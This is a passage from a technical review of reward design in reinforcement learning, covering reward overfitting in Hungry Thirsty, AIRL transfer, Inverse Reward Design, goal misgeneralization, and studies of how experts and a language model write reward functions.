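The difference between slow learning and a wrong final policy matters to anyone who plans to use the agent only after training. A slow learner has a good final policy and might just need more training, but an agent with a wrong final policy may never do the task well. [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] probably fails at γ = 0.99 because the agent learns slowly, since the optimal policy is correct. [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] fails at γ = 0.5 because the final policy is wrong, since not drinking is optimal. Reporting the last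 hundred episodes separately would help distinguish these cases.

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one domain, Hungry Thirsty. Its task metric is unusually easy to learn from. In a task where an agent almost never succeeds by accident, a shaping reward might make so much difference that it helps every learner, and the rankings would then agree more closely. Or the best shaping reward might depend even more on how each learner explores. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

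### When fitting the learner is the aim

Singh and colleagues had already treated it as normal for rewards to depend on the learner. In their evolutionary account, an animal's reward function should make up for the animal's limits.

Their experiments searched 3,240 reward functions in the original version of Hungry Thirsty, trying several learning rates and exploration rates with each one and keeping its best result. This makes the comparison fairer than using one fixed learner, because a reward function isn't ranked lower just because it needs a different learning rate. But keeping only the best result hides how badly a reward function might do at the other settings.

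Many reward functions that took thirst into account beat the best one that depended only on hunger. All of these gave a hungry agent less reward when it was thirsty than when it wasn't. A difference of 0.04 worked best, and performance fell quickly above and below it. With some larger differences, agents spent more of their lives free of thirst but ate less.

Booth and colleagues got a different result in nearly the same environment. Their winner at the standard settings, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], ignores thirst. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Singh and colleagues' agents had 75,000 steps to learn instead of 400,000, so they may have needed more guidance. Their moves could fail, and they lived one continuous life instead of many episodes. Booth and colleagues' nine values also didn't include −0.01, so they could not have found the earlier winner, [−0.05, −0.01,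 1, 0.5].

Singh and colleagues also tested a task in which an agent had to open one of two closed boxes and eat the food inside before it escaped. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave agents more reward when a box was half-open, even though this did not help them eat at first. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it. A reward that looks irrelevant to the task can be very useful to an agent that needs time to practise.

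Fitting a reward function to one learner in this way becomes a problem if researchers then use it to compare that learner with others.

### Searching for rewards that are fast in general

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, looked for properties that make a reward function easy to learn from. They began by generating about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. Only 5,000 of these had the intended optimal policy. Q-learning agents learned this policy at very different speeds depending on which of the 5,000 they were trained on.

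Two measures proved useful. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A wider gap makes it easier to identify the right action from imperfect estimates. The subjective discount is the lowest value to which the discount factor can be reduced while the intended policy stays optimal. A low subjective discount means the agent can find the right action without looking far ahead.

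The subjective discount helps explain part of Booth and colleagues' results. The reward function [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] makes drinking worthwhile at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.5, so its subjective discount must be above 0.5. A designer could calculate the subjective discount before training agents. It would not explain the difference between [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1], because these two reward functions have the same optimal policies at every discount factor.

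Sowerby and colleagues used linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, to find reward functions that score well on these measures. In the lava grid, their reward led to 88,364 correct choices in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the textbook reward. They then tested three pieces of advice on a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end:

- **Penalise each step.** A penalty of 1 per step led to faster learning than a reward of 1 at the goal. When the table starts at zero, penalties push the agent to try new actions.
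- **Increase subgoal rewards towards the goal.** Giving every subgoal the same reward slowed learning compared with giving subgoals no special reward, but rewards that rose along the chain sped it up.
- **Design dense rewards carefully.** A reward in every state worked very well when the linear program chose the values, and much worse when the action gap was close to zero.

The same mechanism could explain both the advice to penalise steps and the failure of large penalties in Hungry Thirsty. Penalties make the agent explore, which helps it find a distant goal. If the penalties are too large for the discount factor and the training time, the agent may still be exploring when it should be using what it has learned. Singh and colleagues similarly suggested that their simplest reward functions did badly because those functions had no negative rewards to encourage exploration.

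Booth and colleagues object that these principles come mainly from one Q-learning algorithm with fixed settings, so a reward that seems to speed up learning in general may only suit that algorithm. Sowerby and colleagues' preliminary results with one other algorithm, R-max, suggest that the principles apply more widely. A useful next step would be to test Sowerby and colleagues' rewards with the learning rates and neural network algorithms in Booth and colleagues' study.

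### Evidence from larger tasks

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Hungry Thirsty experiments. The closest later evidence comes from Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*. They studied simulated control tasks with much larger state spaces and evaluated policies on a separate task metric.

In LunarLander, a probe has to land quickly and safely. The shaped reward includes weights for distance from the landing pad, speed and tilt. Dierkes and colleagues trained PPO agents while varying one of these weights together with one setting of the algorithm, such as the discount factor or learning rate. They tried 100 values of each and trained ten agents for every combination, or 100,000 training runs per pair.

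The best weight for distance changed a lot with the algorithm's settings, the best weight for speed changed less, and the best weight for tilt hardly changed and was usually close to zero. In some cases, a small change in a weight determined whether training succeeded. These results support the main claim from Hungry Thirsty, but they also show that some parts of a reward function are much more sensitive to the learner than others, which a single rank correlation over whole reward functions can't reveal.

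Dierkes and colleagues also tuned the reward weights and the algorithm's settings, separately and together, for PPO and for SAC, another neural network algorithm. The table shows the results for Humanoid, where a simulated robot has to walk as far as possible.

| What they tuned | Distance with PPO | Distance with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,196 | 3,273 |
| Reward weights only | 4,464 | 5,284 |
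| Algorithm settings only | 4,826 | 4,881 |
| Both | 5,433 | 6,033 |

Tuning the reward helped SAC much more than PPO. This may be because the value of a reward function depends on the learner, but the default reward could also have already suited PPO well. In Ant, a similar walking task with a four-legged robot, tuning the reward weights alone did not improve PPO, and tuning them together with the algorithm's settings did no better than tuning the settings alone.

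A direct test of overfitting would train SAC agents with the reward weights tuned for PPO and compare them with SAC agents trained with weights tuned for SAC. The Humanoid results don't include this comparison, so they show that tuning the reward for an algorithm can improve performance, but not how much performance is lost by using that reward with another algorithm.

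## Experiments that change the environment after training

The Hungry Thirsty experiments varied the learner. A designer can also tune a reward function too closely to one environment, such as a single maze or set of maps. Researchers test for this by training again with the same reward in a changed environment.

### How a shaped reward can preserve an old route

In the five-cell corridor with its goal in cell 5, the potential was −0.1 times the distance to the goal, and moving right from cell 2 earned a shaping reward of 0.102. A program can implement shaping rewards in two ways. It can calculate γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) after each move, using the cell the agent actually reaches, or it can store one reward for each state and action in a table, so that moving right from cell 2 always earns 0.102. Both versions give the same rewards in the original corridor.

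Suppose someone now builds a wall between cells 2 and 3 and opens a detour that takes eight steps from cell 2 to the goal. An agent in cell 2 that keeps trying to move right stays where it is.

- **With the table,** it still earns 0.102 per push, or 10.2 in total at γ = 0.99. The detour earns 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93 from the task, and only about 1.7 even if every step on it also earned a bonus of 0.1. The best policy is to push against the wall forever.
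- **With the calculation,** each push earns 0.99 × (−0.3) + 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3 in total. The detour earns the same 0.3 from shaping plus 0.93 from the task, so it is still the best policy.

The calculated version can still slow learning, because its potential points towards the wall. But only the table changes which behaviour is optimal.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general argument that the guarantee for potential-based shaping no longer applies once actions lead to different states than they did in training. The reward table contains r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), where T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from state s in the training environment. When the same action leads to a different state, the Φ terms no longer cancel.

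A reward that doesn't encode a route can also fail in a new layout. In Hungry Thirsty, the reward [0, 0.7, 1, 1] fails when the food is six steps from the water instead of three.

### Rewards learned in one maze and used in another

Fu and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal behaviour, so the same demonstrations are consistent with an expert maximising either the original reward r or the shaped reward r + F. The program may therefore learn a shaped reward that encodes the expert's route.

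Their algorithm, AIRL, uses a classifier, as in adversarial imitation learning, but gives its output D a particular form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the agent's probability of choosing action a in state s, and f is the function the program learns. If f can be any function of state and action, its optimum is the advantage, which is how much worse each action is than the best behaviour from that state. The advantage is the true reward shaped with the best possible potential, but it is tied to actions, as in the corridor table.

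To separate the two, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward g and a shaping term h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" splits the learned reward into a reward term g and a shaping term based on a function h, and keeps only g for use in new environments. The paper proves that if the environment has no randomness and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the true reward and h recovers the optimal value of each state, both up to a constant.

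The first test used random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only reward matched the true reward. After all the transition probabilities were replaced, it led to optimal behaviour, while a reward that depended on both state and action led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

In the maze experiment, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. During training it has to go around a wall on the left, and in the test around a wall on the right. The goal stays in the same place. Except for GAIL, an imitation method that learns only a policy, each method supplied a reward on which Fu and colleagues trained a new agent in the changed maze. Wizwand's *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)*, a public list of benchmark results, gives these scores, where higher is better:

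| What moved to the new maze | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 |
| AIRL reward that depends only on the state | −8.82 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −29.9 |
| AIRL reward that depends on state and action | −31.2 |

The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The state-action reward encouraged the agent to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked. Training a new agent on that reward worked no better than reusing an old policy.

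Other researchers found the same pattern. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports −8.07 for AIRL's state-only reward and −19.28 for the state-action one, though this gap is about half as large. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports −8.87 for the state-only reward. It also reports −7.40 for a version of GAIL with learned weights on states, so a state-only reward isn't the only way to handle the new maze.

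In a harder test, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. With their state-only reward, the robot learned a new way to crawl but scored only 130.3, compared with 315.5 under the true reward. The GAIL policy scored −58.8.

Leaving actions out of the reward can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with a state-action one.

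#### State-only does not mean location-independent

In the maze, the state includes the agent's position, so a state-only reward can specify where the goal is. This reward transferred because the goal stayed in place while the route changed. If the goal had moved, an agent trained on the same reward would have gone to the old location.

Fu and colleagues prove that, when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that works under all possible dynamics must also be state-only. They also prove the converse, that a state-only learned reward works under all possible dynamics, if two conditions hold. First, any two states in the training environment must be connected by a chain of states in which each neighbouring pair can be reached in one step from some common state. Second, the learned reward must reproduce the expert's behaviour in the training environment. *On Reward Transferability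 in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a different condition on the environment, based on the rank of a matrix of transition probabilities.

In the theory behind AIRL, the expert chooses every action with some probability, and better actions have higher probabilities. The second condition requires the learned reward to reproduce all of those probabilities, not just the best action in each state. The reward [0, 0.7, 1, 1] is state-only and makes the correct actions optimal in an easy Hungry Thirsty layout, but it doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do the same in a harder layout.

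The maze experiment is good evidence that a reward can encode a route. It is weaker evidence about hand-written shaping, because an algorithm learned its rewards and Fu and colleagues did not test a potential recalculated from the agent's actual moves in the new maze.

### Rewards written for maps without lava

A reward can also fail because the designer overlooked something that was absent from the training environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) studies this in Lavaland, a grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. Lava, which the designer forgot about, covers 5% of the test maps.

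In one version, the designer's reward is 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and depends only on the terrain under the robot. This reward works in the training maps, but it includes no deliberate penalty for lava, so the robot may take a shortcut across lava in the test maps. The robot plans its path from the reward instead of learning by trial and error, so a poor learning algorithm can't explain the failure.

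This isn't quite reward-function overfitting by Booth and colleagues' definition, which requires the overfit reward to do better than the other reward in training. Here the two would tie, because a reward that penalised lava would have led to the same paths in the training maps. But the consequence is similar, because the designer can't tell from good results in those maps which reward to choose.

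Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training maps:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in the training maps)

The true reward in this formula is the amount earned by a robot that follows the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot infers a range of possible true rewards from the written one.

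Suppose the true reward for lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. All three are consistent with the reward function the designer wrote, because the training maps contain no lava. The average is 0, so a robot that plans with the average still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, here −10, so it goes around.

This reliably avoided the problem in the simple versions of Lavaland, where the robot could identify each type of terrain. It also helped in a harder version where the robot received 50 numerical measurements for each cell and had no category for lava. All methods did worse when a classifier first had to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily label some lava as target.

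The main drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes a good approximation to the true one, and it has to solve many planning problems, which is difficult in large environments. The experiments used simulated designers, whose mistakes may differ from those of real people.

### Writing one reward per grid or one for all

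In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked 30 participants to use sliders to set the reward for each type of terrain in five training grids. In one condition, participants had to find a single reward that worked in all five grids. In the other, they wrote a separate reward for each grid, and a program combined the five rewards by the same kind of inference as in Lavaland.

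Ratner and colleagues then planned paths in 100 new grids and measured regret, the amount of true reward lost compared with the best path. Separate design led to significantly lower regret and took less time. Participants rated it much easier, at 5.49 compared with 2.35 for joint design. A second study, in which 60 people wrote rewards for a simulated robot arm, had similar results. Across the two studies, separate design reduced regret by an average of 69.8% and time by 51.4%.

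The inference program might have caused the improvement, so Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the jointly designed rewards. This reduced regret, but the separately designed rewards still did better.

In further experiments, regret in new grids was lower when fewer rewards produced the right path in the training grids. Many different rewards can produce the right path in an easy grid, so finding one is quick but reveals little about the true reward. A designer who tests only on easy grids can therefore get perfect results with a reward that fails elsewhere.

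Separate design helped most when each grid contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-off was simple in either condition, and with all five, participants had to consider every type at once even when designing separately. In a study that varied the number of grids from three to nine, separate design lowered regret overall but saved significant time only with five grids.

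These percentages probably don't apply directly to ordinary reward design. Participants saw the path they had to reproduce, whereas a real designer has to decide what good behaviour looks like. In addition, the robots planned their paths rather than learning them, so the studies don't show whether the combined rewards are easy to learn from.

### Shaping the environment instead of the reward

Designers can also make a task easier to learn by changing the training environment instead of the reward. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) compared this with reward shaping in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*. In their hunting task, an agent has to pick up an axe and catch a deer. They added deer that walk towards the agent. Once the agent has caught these, only deer that run away are left.

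All agents received 100 for completing a task. Some also received one of two shaping rewards:

- **Distance reward.** The agent loses 0.01 per step for each unit of distance to the next subgoal, and gains 1 for picking up an object it needs.
- **One-time reward.** The agent gains 1 for picking up an object and loses 100 for dropping it.

Co-Reyes and colleagues trained each agent in one continuous life, then tested it on 100 new grids without the easy deer or similar help. They repeated the training with ten random seeds. Agents trained in the modified environments did better on all the tasks than agents trained with shaped rewards, most clearly in hunting and in a factory task where the agent makes an axe from wood and metal.

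One reason is that the modified environments made early success more likely. In the factory task, an agent moving at random took an average of 908 steps to earn its first reward in the original environment and 407 in the modified one.

Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute the poor results of reward shaping to changes to the optimal policy. In their examples, a hunting agent with the distance reward approached the axe and then the deer without touching either, and one with the one-time reward picked up the axe and stood still.

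The sizes of the rewards suggest instead that the first agent had failed to learn the better policy. In an 8 × 8 grid, the distance penalty is at most about 0.14 per step, while catching a deer even once every 100 steps would earn an average of 1 per step. Pursuing the intended task was therefore still the better policy, unless the discount factor was very low.

The factory task is less clear. One agent repeatedly dropped the metal and picked it up again, which should have reduced its reward by about 100 each time, so this was not optimal either. But the agent makes an axe by dropping one material onto the other. If the penalty also applied to that drop, it would cancel the reward for finishing, and the shaped reward would discourage completing the task.

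This comparison shows that shaping the reward can be less effective than changing what the agent encounters, at least with these two shaping rewards, neither of which was potential-based. It doesn't show that the shaped rewards were tied to their training grids, since some of these agents might have failed on those grids too.

### Agents that learned a location without any shaping

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated that agents trained on an unshaped reward can learn to go to where the goal used to be. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent still acts competently in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. When an agent trained on a shaped reward does the same, the shaping is therefore a possible cause, but not the only one.

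In CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, the agent's only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In a maze game, an agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going there after they moved the cheese.

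Both games rewarded the agent only for reaching the object, not for moving right or approaching a corner. The agents learned these habits because the object was always in the same location during training. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem without changing the reward. The habit was more persistent in the maze, where the agent still relied on location when the cheese appeared at random within a small area in the corner, and stopped only when that area was quite large.

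Agents can also treat a means as an end when the means earns no reward. In another game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. If the reward had included a small bonus for each key, a designer might easily have attributed this behavior to the bonus.

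Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by how the agent scores on the reward it was trained on. An agent with a faulty reward scores highly while doing the wrong thing, whereas an agent that has misgeneralized scores poorly. The reward is therefore at fault when the agent collects 10.2 by pushing against the corridor wall, and the policy is at fault when the CoinRun agent runs past the coin and collects nothing.

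Fu and colleagues' maze experiment avoids this confusion for the AIRL rewards because they trained a new agent in the changed maze. That agent had no habits from the old maze, so its route must have come from the reward. For GAIL, they moved the old policy to the new maze without retraining it, so the result could come from either the reward or the policy's old habits.

### Tests from 2026

Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022, and newer learning algorithms could change the results for AIRL, the hunting agents and CoinRun. The Lavaland and slider results don't depend on the learning algorithm, because the robots in those experiments planned their paths.

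*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolved shaping rewards led to better performance in unseen environments than the original reward did. This is evidence that shaping does not always tie an agent to its training environment.

Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped* lists normalised transfer scores from May 2026 of 96 for TRIRL, 29 for NEAR and 6 for AIRL, which suggests that AIRL's success in the maze may be fragile. The list doesn't distinguish between state-only and state-action rewards, so the 6 could come from the version of AIRL that had already failed in 2017. It also compares learned rewards with each other rather than shaped training with unshaped training.

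It is unclear how many other recent experiments use unseen environments to compare agents trained with and without shaping. A convincing experiment would train both kinds of agent in the same grids and test them in new ones. It would then train new agents in the new grids, with and without shaping, to distinguish failures caused by the original agents' learned habits from failures caused by the reward.

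## Studies of how people and language models write reward functions

Booth and colleagues produced most of the rewards in their Hungry Thirsty experiments by combining nine values in every possible way. Real designers write only a few reward functions and have reasons for each one, so those experiments don't show how often designers make mistakes. To find out, the researchers watched 30 people write rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Three studies from 2026 examine language models, which can write a reward function as program code and revise it based on the agent's performance.

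### The experts' task

The participants came from four US research universities. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were PhD students, 5 were master's students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research, studied its methods, or passed a course that covered it in depth.

Each session lasted an hour. Participants chose the four reward numbers, the learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor γ, and could change any of these between training runs. They talked through their reasoning while an experimenter took notes. They had to train at least three agents, and five minutes before the end they submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings. Everyone received $40. The researchers then trained new agents using the submissions and paid another $10 to participants whose submissions ranked in the top ten.

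The first 12 participants used the 6 × 6 grid. They struggled, so the other 18 used the 4 × 4 grid.

Almost all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], without shaping. The bonus may have encouraged this because it depended on performance summed over all of training, which favoured fast learning.

### More than half of the rewards did not encode the task

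Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward with value iteration, a method that computes the best action in every state from the rules of the environment. They ran the resulting policy for 100 episodes and compared its task score with the score of the optimal policy for the sparse reward. They counted a reward function as encoding the task only if the two scores matched for every placement of the food and water.

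| Grid | Participants | Correct with food and water in adjacent corners | Correct with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 | 14 |

Sixteen of the 30 rewards (53%) therefore failed to encode the task. Five failed even in the easy layouts, and the other 11 failed only when the food and water were far apart. The success rate in easy layouts was the same in both grids, but in hard layouts it was 33% in the larger grid and 56% in the smaller one. This fits the earlier calculations for different distances, although the groups are small.

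Many participants may not have seen the problem. The food and water are in opposite corners in 4 of the 12 possible placements, so someone who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance, or (2/3)³, of never seeing one of these hard layouts.

The 53% figure is the study's most reliable result because it doesn't depend on how well any agent learned. But it gives little information about how badly the rewards failed, since a policy that misses a few meals counts the same as one that never eats. It also depends on the participants' choice of γ, so some submissions could have failed even though their four reward values would have worked at γ = 0.99.

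### How many experts overfitted their rewards

To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues took every reward function a participant had tried and trained ten agents on each one with DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings, regardless of the algorithm the participant had chosen. They counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier reward function beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 points with at least one of the three algorithms. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, so this threshold equals four meals per episode.

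By this measure, 15 of 22 participants overfitted, which is the 68% that the study reports. The 22 were participants who had tried more than one reward function and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. Those 15 people are half of all 30 participants. (One person seems to be missing from the count, because 25 submissions were correct in the easy layouts and only two participants tried just one reward function.)

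In the clearest example, a participant first tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which led to about 28 meals per episode with DDQN. The participant then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which led to 0.2.

These two rewards describe almost the same preferences. Shifting and scaling both to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't change the optimal policy in this task, gives about [0, 0.18, 0, 1] and [0, 0.19, 0.10, 1]. The main difference is that the numbers in the second are about 95 times larger. This probably caused the failure, since neural network algorithms such as DDQN can be sensitive to the size of rewards.

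The 68% figure is much less certain than this example. The formal definition requires the submitted reward to have done better than the earlier one in the context where the participant tuned it. The scoring rule doesn't check this, so it also counts participants who simply submitted a worse reward than one they had already tried.

Chance could also inflate the figure. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, so a typical participant's submission was compared with about three others under each of three algorithms, or about nine comparisons in total. If chance produced a four-meal gap in 12% of comparisons, and the comparisons were independent, 68% of participants would appear to have overfitted even if there were no real differences between their reward functions. The actual comparisons aren't independent, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 28 meals. But averages of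 ten agents can easily be off by more than four meals, as the earlier re-run with DDQN showed.

### Experts judged each condition separately

To study how the participants reasoned, Booth and colleagues used thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns in interviews and transcripts. They summarised the participants' statements in 990 short notes, sorted these into 212 detailed themes, and combined those into 10 broad ones.

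Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each condition was in itself. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), being both was worst (−1), and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. With the resulting values, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

The learning algorithm, by contrast, adds up rewards over time. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up or how often the agent would be in each condition.

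One participant understood the problem but did not avoid it. The participant explained that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, especially when combined with a penalty for being both hungry and thirsty, because the agent would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. But the participant's own reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], has both features and, as described earlier, fails in the hard layouts.

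About half of the participants identified a specific error at least once before changing their reward. For example, one realised that the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too large because the agent would likely incur it on every walk back to the water. Others relied on trial and error. One of them set the best and worst conditions to 1 and −1, chose −0.25 for another, and filled in the last with an arbitrary small number.

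Booth and colleagues concluded that participants wrote rewards that didn't encode the task mainly because they ignored how rewards accumulate. Knox and Stone had earlier found a similar habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback.

This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by teaching some participants to think about accumulated reward and comparing their results. Judging conditions separately doesn't always lead to failure. About 25 participants did this, but only 16 submissions failed, so at least 9 of those participants wrote a reward that encoded the task.

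### Trial and error in research practice

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 expert practitioners to see whether the habits from the experiment appeared in their own work. When asked about their most recent reward function, 22 (92%) said they had designed it by trial and error.

Trial and error isn't always harmful, since watching an agent stand at the water is a good way to discover that the reward is wrong. The survey figure measures how common trial and error is, not how often it causes overfitting.

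Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for the same practices in 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Thirteen were all the papers on the subject that they could find in leading robotics and machine learning venues when they began, and the other six came from respected venues that focus more on driving. They studied ten of the 19 more closely and usually wrote to the researchers for missing details about the rewards.

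They judged that 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping and that two more arguably did. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to:

- stay near the centre of the lane
- keep away from other vehicles
- overtake other vehicles
- avoid changing lanes
- stay out of the oncoming lane
- steer straight at all times.

Keeping to a lane and steering straight are usually part of good driving, but they aren't its purpose. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A reward for steering straight would similarly discourage necessary swerves. It depends only on the steering and, like the rewards in Hungry Thirsty, doesn't vary with the agent's location, so it would have this effect anywhere on the road.

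Shaping is especially tempting in driving because much of what matters, such as whether the car arrives, is known only at the end of a long trip. According to the audit, shaping can appear to help by speeding up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. A designer who looks only at the learning curve would see an improvement.

Booth and colleagues also report that all the publications in the audit described designing their rewards by trial and error. This finding is probably based mainly on the ten papers that received closer study, since published papers often say little about how researchers chose their rewards.

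Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping is partly subjective when nobody has written down the true objective. They also audited the rewards by reading and analysing them, without retraining the cars, so the 13 publications show that risky shaping was common but don't establish that it made the cars drive badly.

### Language models that write rewards for grid tasks

Language models could avoid some human mistakes, since their training data includes advice against careless shaping and they can test many rewards without fatigue. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how rewards written by language models fail. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, a written task description, asked it for a reward function in Python, and trained PPO agents on that reward.

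The main experiments used MiniGrid, a collection of grid environments where the agent sees only nearby cells. In the DoorKey tasks, for example, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The reward program could use the agent's position, what it was carrying, and short descriptions of events. The prompt advised the model to give one-time bonuses and avoid continuous rewards.

Wang and colleagues studied the failures by labelling 49 revised reward functions, including some for simulated robots. They found two main kinds of error.

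- **Reward flooding, 23 cases.** The reward pays a small amount on step after step, and these payments drown out the reward for finishing. One DoorKey reward gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.
- **Misread interfaces, 17 cases.** The model misunderstood the program it was writing for. It matched action numbers to the wrong actions, for instance, or used information that the environment didn't provide.

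The other nine cases were mixed or rare, and only one had bonuses that were clearly too small. These counts come from rewards that needed revision, so they don't measure how often the model makes each error. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, and no second group checked them.

Reward flooding is the same error people made in Hungry Thirsty. The agent earns the 0.02 bonus for each step forward, wherever it is and whichever way it faces, so ten steps earn as much as a one-time bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key. It can keep collecting the bonus without making progress, just as the agent in Hungry Thirsty can keep collecting reward at the water.

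Language models can misread the interface, an error the human participants couldn't make because they only had to fill in four numbers. This error may become rarer as models improve at programming, but reward flooding can occur even in code that works as its writer intended.

#### What revision fixed

Wang and colleagues also let the model revise its rewards up to three times. Before each revision, they trained an agent for 500 episodes and gave the model the agent's average reward, its success rate and an automated diagnosis. For example, if the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, the diagnosis was that the agent was collecting reward without solving the task. Wang and colleagues then trained a new agent for 3,000 episodes on the final reward.

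The table shows success rates over the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | Model's first reward | Revised reward | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 64.3% | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
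| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In three harder grids, success stayed below 8% with every reward in the table. Shaping also hurt performance in some tasks. Without shaping, agents solved the small DoorKey grid almost every time, but the model's first rewards lowered their success rate to 85.3%. In FourRooms, the unshaped reward did best.

The average of 58.3% in the larger DoorKey grid combines very different results from good and bad rewards. To separate the effect of the reward from luck in training, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five rewards and five random seeds. They estimated that the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation in results (uncertainty range 66% to 100%), so training again with a bad reward would have helped very little.

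Extra training time doesn't explain the benefit of revision either. When agents trained on the first reward for as many episodes as the whole revision process used, they reached 57.9% in DoorKey 8 × 8 and 54.8% in KeyCorridor, far below the results with revised rewards.

The content of the feedback mattered more than the chance to try again:

| Information given to the model | DoorKey 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor |
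|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a general list of common errors | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus a diagnosis of the latest run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list of errors clearly helped in KeyCorridor. Results varied widely between runs, so the extra gain from diagnosing each run could be due to chance in both tasks. In a simple alternative, the model wrote three separate rewards and the program kept the best, which reached 92.3% and 60.1%.

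The diagnosis could also mislead the model. The simulated running and hopping tasks had no success signal, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while the agent earned rewards of about 2,000. It therefore warned of reward hacking after every run, and the model responded by removing useful parts of its reward. Turning off this warning seemed to help in KeyCorridor, where success rose from 71% to 100%, though each figure comes from only three runs.

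### Robots that reached the goal in the wrong way

A reward can lead to high task success and still produce behaviour that the designer didn't ask for. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated robots, comparing the Reward Design Agent with Eureka, an earlier system that also uses a language model to write rewards.

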